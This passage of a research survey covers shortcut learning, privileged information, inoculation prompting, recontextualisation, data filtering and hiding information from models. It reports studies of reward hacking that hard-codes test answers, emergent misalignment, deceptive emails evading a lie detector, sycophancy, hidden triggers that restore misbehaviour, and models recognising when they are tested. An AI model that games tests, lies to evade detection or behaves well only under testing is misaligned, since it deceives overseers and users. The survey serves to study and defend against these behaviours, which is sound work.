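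Lopez-Paz and colleagues suggest that a teacher could prepare the student for changes in conditions, but they offer no theorem. Other researchers have the teacher convey more than its answers. In *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024), the student learns from the teacher's maps of how much each part of an image influenced the output. A student that gave the right answer because of the background would have the wrong map. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains the student to match the teacher's internal layers, and tests this method with shortcuts that agree with the label in every training image. Both methods address which computation the student learns, but they depend on a teacher that already uses the intended one, and the first assumes that such a teacher exists.

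Training a student to imitate a teacher that sees the cue may reward the student for reconstructing it. Suppose a teacher for the pneumonia task knows which hospital each scan came from, and gives similar lungs a probability of 80% at one hospital and 40% at another. The designers have cropped out the metal token, so the student can't read the hospital directly. If it has no other way to identify the hospital, its best answer is 60% for both. But if the scans still differ in contrast or framing, it can match the teacher more closely by learning to recognise the hospital from those differences.

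## Supplying the cue openly during training

Designers could give their pneumonia model the hospital each scan came from as an input, instead of hiding it. Detecting the hospital from the pixels would then improve the model's predictions little, because the model can already use that input to predict the part of the labels that depends on the hospital. Once the model is in use, the designers enter the same hospital for every patient or leave the entry blank.

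Statisticians know the trouble with hiding the hospital as *omitted-variable bias*. Suppose that the labels follow the rule

y = x + c

where x and c each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. The designers want the model to learn how y depends on x itself, which is one for one. A regression on x alone gives x a coefficient of

Cov(x, y) / Var(x) = (1 + 0.5) / 1 = 1.5

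The extra 0.5 is the effect of c, which the regression can reach only through x. If the designers include c, the regression gives x and c a coefficient of 1 each. They can then set c to 0 and predict y from x with the right coefficient. The average squared errors of the two models depend on how x and c are related when the models are in use:

| Covariance of x and c in use | Trained on x alone | Trained on x and c, with c then set to 0 |
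|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as in training | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 1.75 | 1.00 |

The biased model is better while the correlation lasts, because x then helps to predict c. It is worse once the correlation disappears.

Supplying c helps here because c contributes to the labels. The brake light in de Haan and colleagues' driving example predicted the labels without contributing to them, so a network that received it could fit the labels without learning anything about the road.

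The method also needs x and c to vary separately. If c always equals x, then y = 2x, and a regression can put a coefficient of 2 on x, or 2 on c, or 1 on each, without error. Position and shape are matched in the same way in the pictures of stars and moons. A network that receives the position as a separate input may rely on it entirely, and would then give the same answer for every picture once the designers hold the position input constant.

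### Absorbing wrong labels

Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer and Marginalize*, use an extra input to deal with wrong labels. In their example, a lazy or malicious annotator labels images at random. A network that can't distinguish this annotator's labels from the others has to fit them using the images, which damages what it learns about images. A network that also receives the annotator's identity can use that input to account for the random labels, which they call *explaining away* the noise.

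Collier and colleagues tested the idea on 2,500 simulated points along a sine wave, about 30% of which had a random value from a bad annotator. They gave one network an input showing which points these were and trained the other without it. They then froze the features that each network had learned and fitted a linear model to them, without any information about the annotator. The first network's features gave a nearly perfect fit to the average label at each point, and the second network's features gave a much worse one. In a version with two classes, the classifier built on the first network's features agreed with the best possible classifier 96.7% of the time, compared with 91.0% for the second.

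TRAM, the two-branch network that Provodin and colleagues later tested, does both steps in a single training run. The informed branch shapes the features while the other branch learns to predict from them.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, investigated which privileged features make this work. They used image collections in which between 40% and 84% of the training labels were wrong, and trained TRAM with four kinds of feature:

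- the original records, such as how long an annotator took or how confident a labelling model was
- an indicator of whether each label was right
- the training label itself
- the training label if it was wrong, and zeros if it was right

The table gives accuracy in per cent on correctly labelled test images.

| Privileged features | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N | ImageNet-PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
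| None (an ordinary network) | 55.0 | 80.6 | 60.4 | 47.7 |
| Original records | 64.9 | 80.5 | 59.7 | 53.3 |
| Right-or-wrong indicator | 63.3 | 87.9 | 62.4 | 53.6 |
| The label itself | 38.3 | 48.9 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| The label, only where it was wrong | 67.8 | 89.3 | 67.4 | 56.5 |

As with supplying the position of a star, supplying the label itself was disastrous because the network could copy the answer without using the image. Supplying only the wrong labels worked best on all four collections. The network could then memorise those labels easily but still needed the images to learn the right ones. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this a beneficial learning shortcut because it keeps the wrong labels from affecting the features. The indicator, which marks the wrong labels but leaves the network to memorise them from the image, worked less well.

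Nobody has such features in practice, since designers who knew which labels were wrong would correct or discard them. But the comparison can help designers identify useful records, such as those about individual labels in CIFAR-10H. The records in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N were averages over batches of images, so they contained little information about any one label, and TRAM gained nothing from them.

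TRAM's two-branch design can't fully explain its results on the image collections, although Provodin and colleagues attributed its advantage in a synthetic test to that design. Every row of the table except the first used the same design, yet accuracy on CIFAR-10N ranged from 48.9% to 89.3%, and with uninformative records the design did no better than an ordinary network. However, the 10-point gain on CIFAR-10H is measured against an ordinary network, not against TRAM with zeros in place of the records, so part of it may come from the design.

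The real datasets on which Provodin and colleagues found no benefit also had a different kind of privileged information, such as clicks and patients' incomes, which help to predict the right answer. Explaining away requires information that helps to predict a mistake, such as an annotator's record. It also affects which computation the network learns, whereas Vapnik's bounds concern how many examples a student needs.

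### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

With a language model, designers can supply the extra input as an instruction. In *inoculation prompting*, they add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, leave the responses unchanged, and remove the request when the model is in use. Two groups published the method in October 2025.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give the simplest demonstration in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the trained model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. When they instead used an instruction to capitalise, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary letters.

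They also used the method against *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced these answers for three datasets. The models still learned the behavior in the training data, such as writing insecure code, so the instruction only limited how far that behavior spread.

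The regression example doesn't fully explain these results. A regression learns the effect of c by comparing examples with different values of c, but here every example has the same instruction, so the data alone can't show whether the Spanish comes from the instruction or from a general habit. However, a language model already responds to instructions before the new training begins. If it would answer in Spanish when asked to, it has little to learn from the Spanish answers, so training should do little to change its general behaviour.

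Tan and colleagues tested this account by first teaching a small model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish and another named Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, although it hadn't worked before the model learned about Bob. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect. For insecure code, a prompt that described the model as a writer of code, without mentioning flaws, did not work.

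### Restaurant reviews and hard-coded answers

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in the other paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to a shortcut of the kind that Geirhos and colleagues describe. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each review came with tags for the topics it mentioned. In the training data, reviews with the tag "ambiance" always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all the others had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on the tag would do badly.

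The inoculated models received an instruction in training that described the pattern, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews". The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, and the worst still did substantially better than a warning added only at test time. Instructions that named the wrong tag, such as food or shoe size, did much worse. The model could see the cue, which was the tag, with or without the instruction. The instruction supplied the link between the tag and the rating, so the model didn't have to learn it from the data.

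Wichers and colleagues tested this on reward hacking, using short Python exercises with one test case in each prompt. Every training solution was a hack that returned the value this test expected. They trained a Qwen base model with 7 billion parameters, then ran its solutions to new exercises on the visible test and two hidden ones. When the training prompts asked for code that passed only the visible test, the resulting models hacked less and solved more exercises than models trained without such a request. With two of the four versions of this request, they even did better than the model before training, although they were trained only on hacks. Wichers and colleagues think the models learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the hacks without learning to hack. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on writing in C#, were much less effective, so the change of prompt between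 training and testing doesn't by itself explain the result.

### Choosing the instruction

The account above implies that an instruction should work better the more strongly it brings out the behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues express this in a rough formula. In slightly simplified notation, the level of the behaviour under ordinary prompts after training is

b₀ + k × (b_data − b_prompt)

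where b₀ is its level under ordinary prompts before training, b_data its level in the training data, and b_prompt the level that the instruction brings out before training. The constant k is the share of what the model learns under the instruction that carries over to ordinary prompts.

Suppose a model hacks 10% of the time, 90% of the training solutions are hacks, and k is 0.9. If an instruction has no effect on the untrained model, b_prompt stays at 10%, and the trained model hacks 10 + 0.9 × 80 = 82% of the time. If the instruction raises hacking to 50% before training, the trained model hacks 46% of the time. If it raises hacking to 90%, the trained model stays at its original 10%, because the instruction already produces hacks as often as they appear in the training data.

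Designers can measure b_prompt without training anything, so they can use the formula to compare instructions with little compute. In four of the settings that Wichers and colleagues tried, the correlation between how well an instruction elicited the behaviour and how well it inoculated against it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90, and was highest for the restaurant reviews.

Elicitation is a useful guide to which prompts will inoculate a model, but it can't be the only mechanism. None of the instructions made the raw Qwen model hack before training, yet they still inoculated it. A worked example of a hack elicited no hacking from another model but inoculated it well. Small changes of wording also mattered a lot. In a test of sycophancy, where the model learned to agree with whatever solution a user proposed, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well and "Respond as if the above solution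 is correct" worked poorly.

### Recontextualisation

Both groups trained on fixed sets of responses. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own, and a request to hack may lead it to find hacks that it would otherwise have missed. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, avoid this by using one prompt to generate responses and another to train on them. If the designers are worried about deception, the steps are:

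1. The model responds to an ordinary prompt, or to one with an added instruction to be honest.
2. The usual reward function scores the response, with all its flaws.
3. The designers replace the prompt with a more permissive one, for example by adding an instruction to lie to the user.
4. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely under the new prompt, and the cycle repeats.

The training prompt must be more permissive of misbehaviour than the generation prompt. For example, the training prompt might tell the model to lie. If an honest response then scores well, the model learns to be honest even when told to lie. If a dishonest response scores well, the model learns to lie when told to, which is less harmful than learning to lie unasked. Using a training prompt that is less permissive than the generation prompt makes hacking more common.

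In one test, the model's responses could exploit a crude measure of quality, such as a count of keywords. Exploitation increased when both steps used the same prompt, whether that prompt encouraged it, discouraged it or was neutral. Recontextualisation reduced exploitation below its original level. A general instruction to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than one that named the exploit. This is encouraging for designers who don't know exactly how a model will cheat, though Wichers and colleagues found that specific instructions worked better for the restaurant reviews.

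A second experiment used the same kind of Python exercises as before. Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini three test cases for each exercise, the first of which was always wrong, and trained it on the solutions it wrote that passed the most tests. A correct program fails the wrong test, so programs that treated that case specially scored highest. Recontextualised models generally did better than models trained in the standard way, especially when the evaluation prompt encouraged hacking.

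The third test used a lie detector that caught 70% of the lies in a model's emails. Azarbal and colleagues gave undetected lies a score of 2, truthful emails 1 and detected lies −1, and trained a reward model to reproduce this ranking. If the scores themselves were the reward, lying would score higher on average than telling the truth once the detector caught fewer than a third of the lies, so a model could gain reward by learning to evade it. All four recontextualised versions, including one that only removed an instruction to be honest, earned more true reward (the reward with every deceptive email counted as 0) than standard training did.

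They then repeated the experiment with a detector that caught 95% of lies. Standard training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4% and earned a true reward of 1.90, while recontextualisation reduced deception to 6.0% and earned 1.71. Recontextualisation therefore offers protection against a flawed reward, but does slightly worse than standard training if the reward turns out to be sound.

Supplying the cue openly also made models somewhat worse at following instructions. In the lie-detector experiment, the training prompts always told the model to lie, but only 25% of its responses were deceptive at the start. Azarbal and colleagues suggest that the model could learn from this that it doesn't follow instructions. GPT-4.1-mini improved less on an instruction-following benchmark than it did with standard training, or got slightly worse, though the differences were small. In the lie-detector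 experiment, the decline appeared only with the weaker detector.

### Behaviour that comes back

In the regression, setting c to 0 leaves its coefficient unchanged, so the effect of c returns if someone later enters a different value. Inoculated models are similar. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained small Qwen models on harmful advice under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt restored.

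Harmless prompts can make a model misbehave, which is more surprising and more worrying than a model misbehaving when told to be evil. Tan and colleagues had already found that "You write secure code" could bring back emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" had the same effect on GPT-4.1 models inoculated during training on insecure code. The prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

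In another of their experiments, GPT-4.1 learned to answer as Adolf Hitler whenever a question came with a certain formatting instruction. After ordinary training, it gave Hitler's name 31% of the time. After training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time when they had no system prompt. With the training prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back at substantial rates, though these varied widely between models. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only under prompts very close to it.

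To predict which prompts are dangerous, Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal state just before it answered with its average state on the inoculated training examples. Across prompts, the similarity of these states had a rank correlation with the rate of misaligned answers of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. For a standard measure of similarity in meaning, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51. In models inoculated against capital letters, the correlation was at least 0.90 for the internal measure and slightly negative for the measure of meaning. A developer could use the internal measure to search for triggers before release, but the results don't show that the similar state causes the behaviour.

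The problem is smaller when the model writes its own training responses under the inoculation prompt. In the formula, b_data and b_prompt are then nearly equal, so there is little left to learn. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the exact training prompt, GPT-4.1 was misaligned 11.6% of the time when trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% when trained on another model's. Training on its own answers also meant that prompts similar to the training prompt no longer had any effect. But for Qwen3-32B, training on its own answers did not substantially reduce the problem.

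Inoculation can also suppress behaviour that the designers want. The instruction to speak Spanish made GPT-4.1 learn capital letters less well. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on playful, empathetic responses with an instruction to be playful, it learned neither trait. Their formula accounts for this, because a request for playfulness already brings out some empathy and so leaves less to learn. Another reason, proposed by Riché and Warncke in 2026, is that any fixed training prompt can tie everything the model learns, including good habits, to that prompt.

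### Repairs

One response to both problems is to inoculate only some examples. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, studied datasets in which most responses had both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and 5% had only the wanted one. They repeated these clean examples to make up a quarter of the training data, and paired them with varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt. This varies c, which plain inoculation does not, so the model can learn from the difference between responses with and without the request.

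Averaged over six pairs of traits, the method kept more of the wanted trait and less of the unwanted one than plain inoculation did. Repeating the clean examples without changing their prompts helped less. Bad examples mistakenly sorted among the clean ones made the unwanted trait considerably more common, but clean examples mistakenly given the inoculation prompt did little harm.

The unwanted trait still appears when a user asks for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues mixed clean responses into the inoculated examples, which weakened the trait roughly in proportion to the share of clean responses. They also trained models to show the trait only when the request included a password, which a developer could then delete from users' messages.

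Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of additional weights, which a user can't supply by typing. They train this adapter to produce the unwanted trait, keep it attached and frozen while a second adapter learns the task, and then remove it. This works even for behaviour that no prompt can elicit, such as writing in a cipher the model hasn't learned yet, where inoculation prompting failed. The basic version also left far fewer unexpected triggers, though it kept less of the wanted traits. Averaged over nine settings, the adapters offered better trade-offs than the alternatives, but the margins of error were wide.

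The cue can also be a new word, but a new word means nothing to the model at first, so it can't account for anything in the data. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, gave one a meaning by training a model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a "quarantine" mode. They then trained the model on risky advice with the quarantine word in the prompt. Without the word, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but had not been trained on the documents. Plain inoculation prompting did better still, and the results did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model.

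Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, had more success with a method that needs fewer resources. They taught a model a new token using about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the unwanted trait and one without, and changed only the numbers that represent the token. They then used the token as the inoculation prompt, mixed in clean examples as Dymkiewicz and colleagues recommend, and deleted the token before release. On a Qwen model trained on dangerous sports advice, typing the English inoculation prompt or a close variant produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method and 0.1% of the time after Africa and Holmes's.

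The unwanted trait stayed in the model and returned when Africa and Holmes put the token back. They see this as an advantage for abilities that a developer may want to keep for trusted users, such as knowledge of hacking. The method did not work for sycophancy or harassment, and an OLMo model lost part of the wanted trait. Another technique, gradient routing, collects the unwanted learning in separate weights that the developer then deletes. It leaked less of the unwanted trait on nearly every task, but on sports advice a Gemma model showed the wanted trait in only 13% of answers, compared with 89% with the new token.

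### Use in production

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its commercial models. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 report by MacDiarmid and colleagues that the technique reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning. Africa and Holmes write that Anthropic used it in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

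The 75–90% figure refers to the wider misbehaviour that hacking can lead to, and a model may still hack. Africa and Holmes cite work by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking itself during reinforcement learning. Production training probably resembles the more favourable experiments of Dubiński and colleagues, since the model trains on its own responses and reasons before answering. Both features generally weakened hidden triggers in those experiments, but neither removed them. A developer who tests an inoculated model only under ordinary prompts could therefore miss these triggers.

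## Whether hidden information stays hidden

Withholding a cue works only if the model can't recover it from something else. Designers can mask a dashboard light because it covers one known patch of the image. Facts about people, or about how designers train and test models, are harder to hide because they are spread across much of what people write and make. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers hiding such facts from a model, but concludes that, for now, researchers should look for methods that work even if the model knows them.

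### Honest answers and predicted answers

Christiano contrasts two policies (rules for turning inputs into outputs) that a model might learn when people train it to answer questions. The intended policy answers honestly, while the *instrumental policy* predicts what a human would say or, more generally, does whatever games the loss function.

Suppose people train a weather-forecasting model on their own answers to questions such as "Is it raining in the valley?" They answer by looking at a radar map, on which a flock of birds can look like rain. If the model has detected the birds, an honest policy answers no, while an instrumental policy, which predicts what people would say, answers yes. The two policies differ only when people are wrong, and the labels then favour the instrumental policy because it reproduces people's mistakes.

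The instrumental policy may also be easier to learn. If a model already predicts people's behaviour for other purposes, the instrumental policy can reuse that ability, whereas an honest policy has to translate what the model knows into terms people use. Hiding facts about humans is meant to remove this advantage.

The compression account of Marty and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much hiding could achieve. Suppose that people get 2% of the answers wrong, that a good enough description of people would predict every mistake, and that the two policies otherwise take the same number of bits to encode. The honest policy then needs about 0.14 extra bits per answer to encode the mistakes, or 1,414 bits over 10,000 answers. A model that already has the description can predict the mistakes with almost no extra bits. If it has to build the description from scratch, this will probably take far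 more than 1,414 bits, so the honest policy takes fewer bits overall. With a million answers, however, the honest policy needs about 141,000 extra bits, and building a description of people may reduce the total.

### What the training answers reveal

Christiano considers two ways a system could arrive at the instrumental policy. One is to reuse a ready-made model of humans. A system with no information about humans would have nothing to reuse, so perfect secrecy would solve this problem. But he thinks some information will inevitably leak, because human artefacts reveal how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. The system could use this partial knowledge to predict answers and end up somewhere between the two policies. He writes that moderate leakage might be harmless but would make him "quite uncomfortable".

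The other way is to learn a translation from the system's picture of the world into the human one. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* describes a hard case in which this translation is the simplest way to answer questions. Hiding facts about humans doesn't help here, because the training answers already contain enough information to infer how humans see the world. Thousands of answers about rain would show that people rely on the radar map, even if the system had never read anything about people.

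Christiano also worries more broadly about any alignment method that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. He objects to this as "security through obscurity", which in computer security means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Cryptographers prefer to assume that attackers know the method and to keep only a key secret.

He makes an exception for something like a secret key. He sometimes hopes that designers can make the training process too complex for the instrumental policy to reason about by adding more machine-learning systems to it. Unlike a fixed list of hidden facts, this complexity can grow. He compares this approach to hiding a key, or to assuming that the defender has more computing power than the attacker.

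Christiano could imagine returning to the original proposal if other approaches failed, because hiding facts about humans does defeat the specific arguments he gave in two earlier posts for why the instrumental policy is hard to avoid.

### Training a model to forget

A reader of Christiano's post raised the possibility of instead designing a system that forgets a fact however often it learns it. A further comment describes how this would work. A second model, the adversary, tries to extract the fact from the first model's intermediate calculations, and training changes the first model until the adversary fails.

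This test is informative only if the adversary hasn't already learned the fact. An adversary that has learned how humans think can answer questions about them regardless of what the first model's calculations contain. If designers start with an adversary that hasn't learned this and train it to answer such questions, the adversary may learn the facts from that training. If they limit its training time or computing power to prevent this, the first model's calculations may still contain the facts in a form that the adversary can't decode.

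The problem disappears if the fact varies, like the result of a coin toss, because an adversary can't know it in advance. If the adversary keeps guessing right, it must be getting the information from the model. To test in the same way whether a model has forgotten what humans are like, designers would need many worlds with different kinds of humans.

### Proxies and fairness through unawareness

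Fairness researchers have tested this kind of forgetting with facts that do vary, such as the race or gender of a text's author. *Fairness through unawareness* means leaving such an attribute out of a model's input so that its decisions don't depend on it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, call this naive because other features can act as proxies for it.

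Weak proxies become strong when combined. Suppose that each of several words indicates the author's group correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote over 11 such words is right about 75% of the time, and over 101 words about 98%. Deleting the few most revealing words therefore may not help much. The gain from combining words is smaller in practice because real words are not independent, but a long text contains many weakly revealing words.

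Elazar and Goldberg trained networks on tweets for two tasks that have no inherent connection with the author's race, gender or age. The tasks were to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, and whether it had mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that the attribute didn't predict the label. After training, they froze each network and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from the network's internal representation of a tweet. They then repeated the experiment with an adversary, a classifier trained to predict the attribute while the network was trained to make it fail. The table gives the attacker's accuracy in per cent, where random guessing would score 50.

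| Task | Attribute | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The adversary removed only some of the information, though its low accuracy made the removal look complete. In the emoji task, its accuracy fell to 49%, but the attacker, with the same architecture and data, reached 56%, and 59.7% on tweets that neither had seen. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed all the information.

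In a second version of the data, the attribute was correlated with the label, so reconstructing it could help the network predict the label, as in omitted-variable bias. Under ordinary training, the attacker's accuracy at predicting race in the emoji task rose from 64.5% to 73.5%.

Race was an extreme case, because the dataset's creators had inferred it partly from the words in the tweets. The attacker's success also shows only that the information is present in the network, not that the network's decisions depend on it. But an adversary's failure to recover the information doesn't guarantee to designers that it is absent.

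### Facts that no document states

A language model can also infer a fact that its designers have removed from every training document. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and five places with code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so each document revealed little about a place's location, and the researchers added noise to the distances. The model then did better than chance on questions such as which country City 50337 was in and what people ate there, without seeing any of the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

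In other experiments, models trained on single coin flips could tell whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of numbers could write down the function that connected them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt than after training on thousands, so it probably inferred the facts during training instead of recalling examples and working out the facts when asked.

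These experiments gave the models favourable conditions for inferring the hidden facts. The distances determine the city almost completely, and the training set contained about 5,000 of them for each place. Even so, the models failed to learn some functions, and the researchers call the ability unreliable, especially when smaller models have to infer complex facts. Deleting every statement of a fact therefore isn't always enough to hide it, but the experiments don't measure how often a model will infer a dangerous fact from ordinary text.

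A model may be able to infer the purpose of its training from the training examples. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites work by Betley and colleagues in which models could describe the behaviour they were being trained to display. Hiding the designers' intentions from a model may therefore achieve little if its training examples all point to them.

### Filtering at scale

The evidence that hidden information stays hidden is stronger when developers remove a whole subject from *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The models did much worse on questions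 about the subject and no worse on unrelated ones.

The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing information during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the subject. Attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps. However, the filtered models could still use the information when it appeared in their prompts, for example through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined further training with such a tool.

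Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens because models can learn from fragments in otherwise harmless documents. GPT-2, for instance, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English text. Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to keep the rest of biology. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. On two sets of medical exam questions, models trained on filtered data scored close to chance.

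The factor, which measures the gap between a filtered and an unfiltered model, grew with model size. But the filtered models also got better at predicting medical text as they grew, only more slowly than the unfiltered ones. The result therefore doesn't show that a much larger model would remain ignorant, or rule out Christiano's worry about increasingly sophisticated systems.

Filtering has a clear advantage over *unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. Rathi and Radford found filtering ten times as robust to further training as a leading unlearning method. They argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. Anthropic gives a similar reason for filtering harmful information out of its pretraining data. An unlearned model may still have the knowledge in a form that a test doesn't detect, just as Elazar and Goldberg's networks kept information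 that the adversary missed.

### Models that shouldn't know the future

Language models trained only on old books and newspapers provide an unusually clear test of filtering, because any information they contain about later events is a leak. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931 in *Introducing talkie*. They filtered out documents with anachronisms, but the model can still give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. An earlier, smaller version could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president. Such facts can get in through misdated documents or modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

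*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) measured how much later information gets through by asking several models about historical events. An answer counted as correct if it added accurate information, even without the right year. Talkie answered correctly for 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of events after it. The paper's own model has a cutoff of 1913, and the two versions trained to follow instructions each answered correctly for about 20% of events before it, and for 0.3% and 0.6% of events after it. Most later events therefore stayed hidden, though the test can't detect subtler leaks such as modern social values.

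Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that the archive had dated by the year the series began. In both cases the training data contained the later facts, so the model didn't have to deduce them.

Hidden information can also leak in through feedback, much as Christiano feared. Levine and colleagues used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers in later training. They acknowledge that this inevitably brings in modern influence, and report that the smaller version spoke in listicles afterward. Luo and colleagues avoided modern answers by building every training answer from the words of a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of common function words.

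Filtering examples by their meaning can also miss information that they carry in other ways. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models picked up a teacher's preference for destructive actions from examples that the researchers had already filtered. A language model then checked the meaning of all 1,200 examples and found only one more to remove. Removing it did not reduce the transfer, which averaged 35.5% before and 41.8% after. Results varied widely between training runs, so the increase means little.

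### Hiding a subject or adding better examples

None of these experiments removed what Christiano proposed to hide, which is closer to information about how AI systems behave and how developers train them. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. One set described Claude as often hacking its reward, and the other as never doing so. Neither set contained examples of hacking. On tasks that tempted the models to hack, the largest model's rate of hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second.

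These documents made up a very large share of the additional training, and the effects were much weaker after realistic post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Still, information about reward hacking clearly can make a model hack more, which is a reason to hide it. But the second set of documents mentioned reward hacking about as often as the first and made the model hack less, which counts against hiding the whole subject.

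In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared the two remedies. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. A third learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents about misaligned AI systems, and a fourth from ordinary text plus synthetic documents about well-behaved ones.

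| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Hiding helped, but adding good examples helped much more, and doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the rate of 45% doesn't indicate a strong tendency to misbehave. The results also come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, so they may not predict how a capable model acts.

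After post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to descriptions of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct later. If so, hiding the subject could make correction harder. Rathi and Radford looked for a similar problem in their medical experiment and didn't find one, since models trained on filtered tokens learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did.

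Developers could hide only facts about the safeguards themselves. O'Brien and three co-authors report that filtering out text on how AI systems could subvert their safeguards greatly reduced models' knowledge of that subject but preserved their general knowledge of machine learning.

### Whether a model knows it is being tested

Developers don't usually tell a model when they are testing it, and a model that could tell might behave well only during tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise a test. They showed each model 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked questions such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need for the answer. They scored each transcript using the model's answers to up to five such questions, chosen separately for each model.

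They report the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). This matches Christiano's objection, which predicts that secrets become harder to keep from models as they improve.

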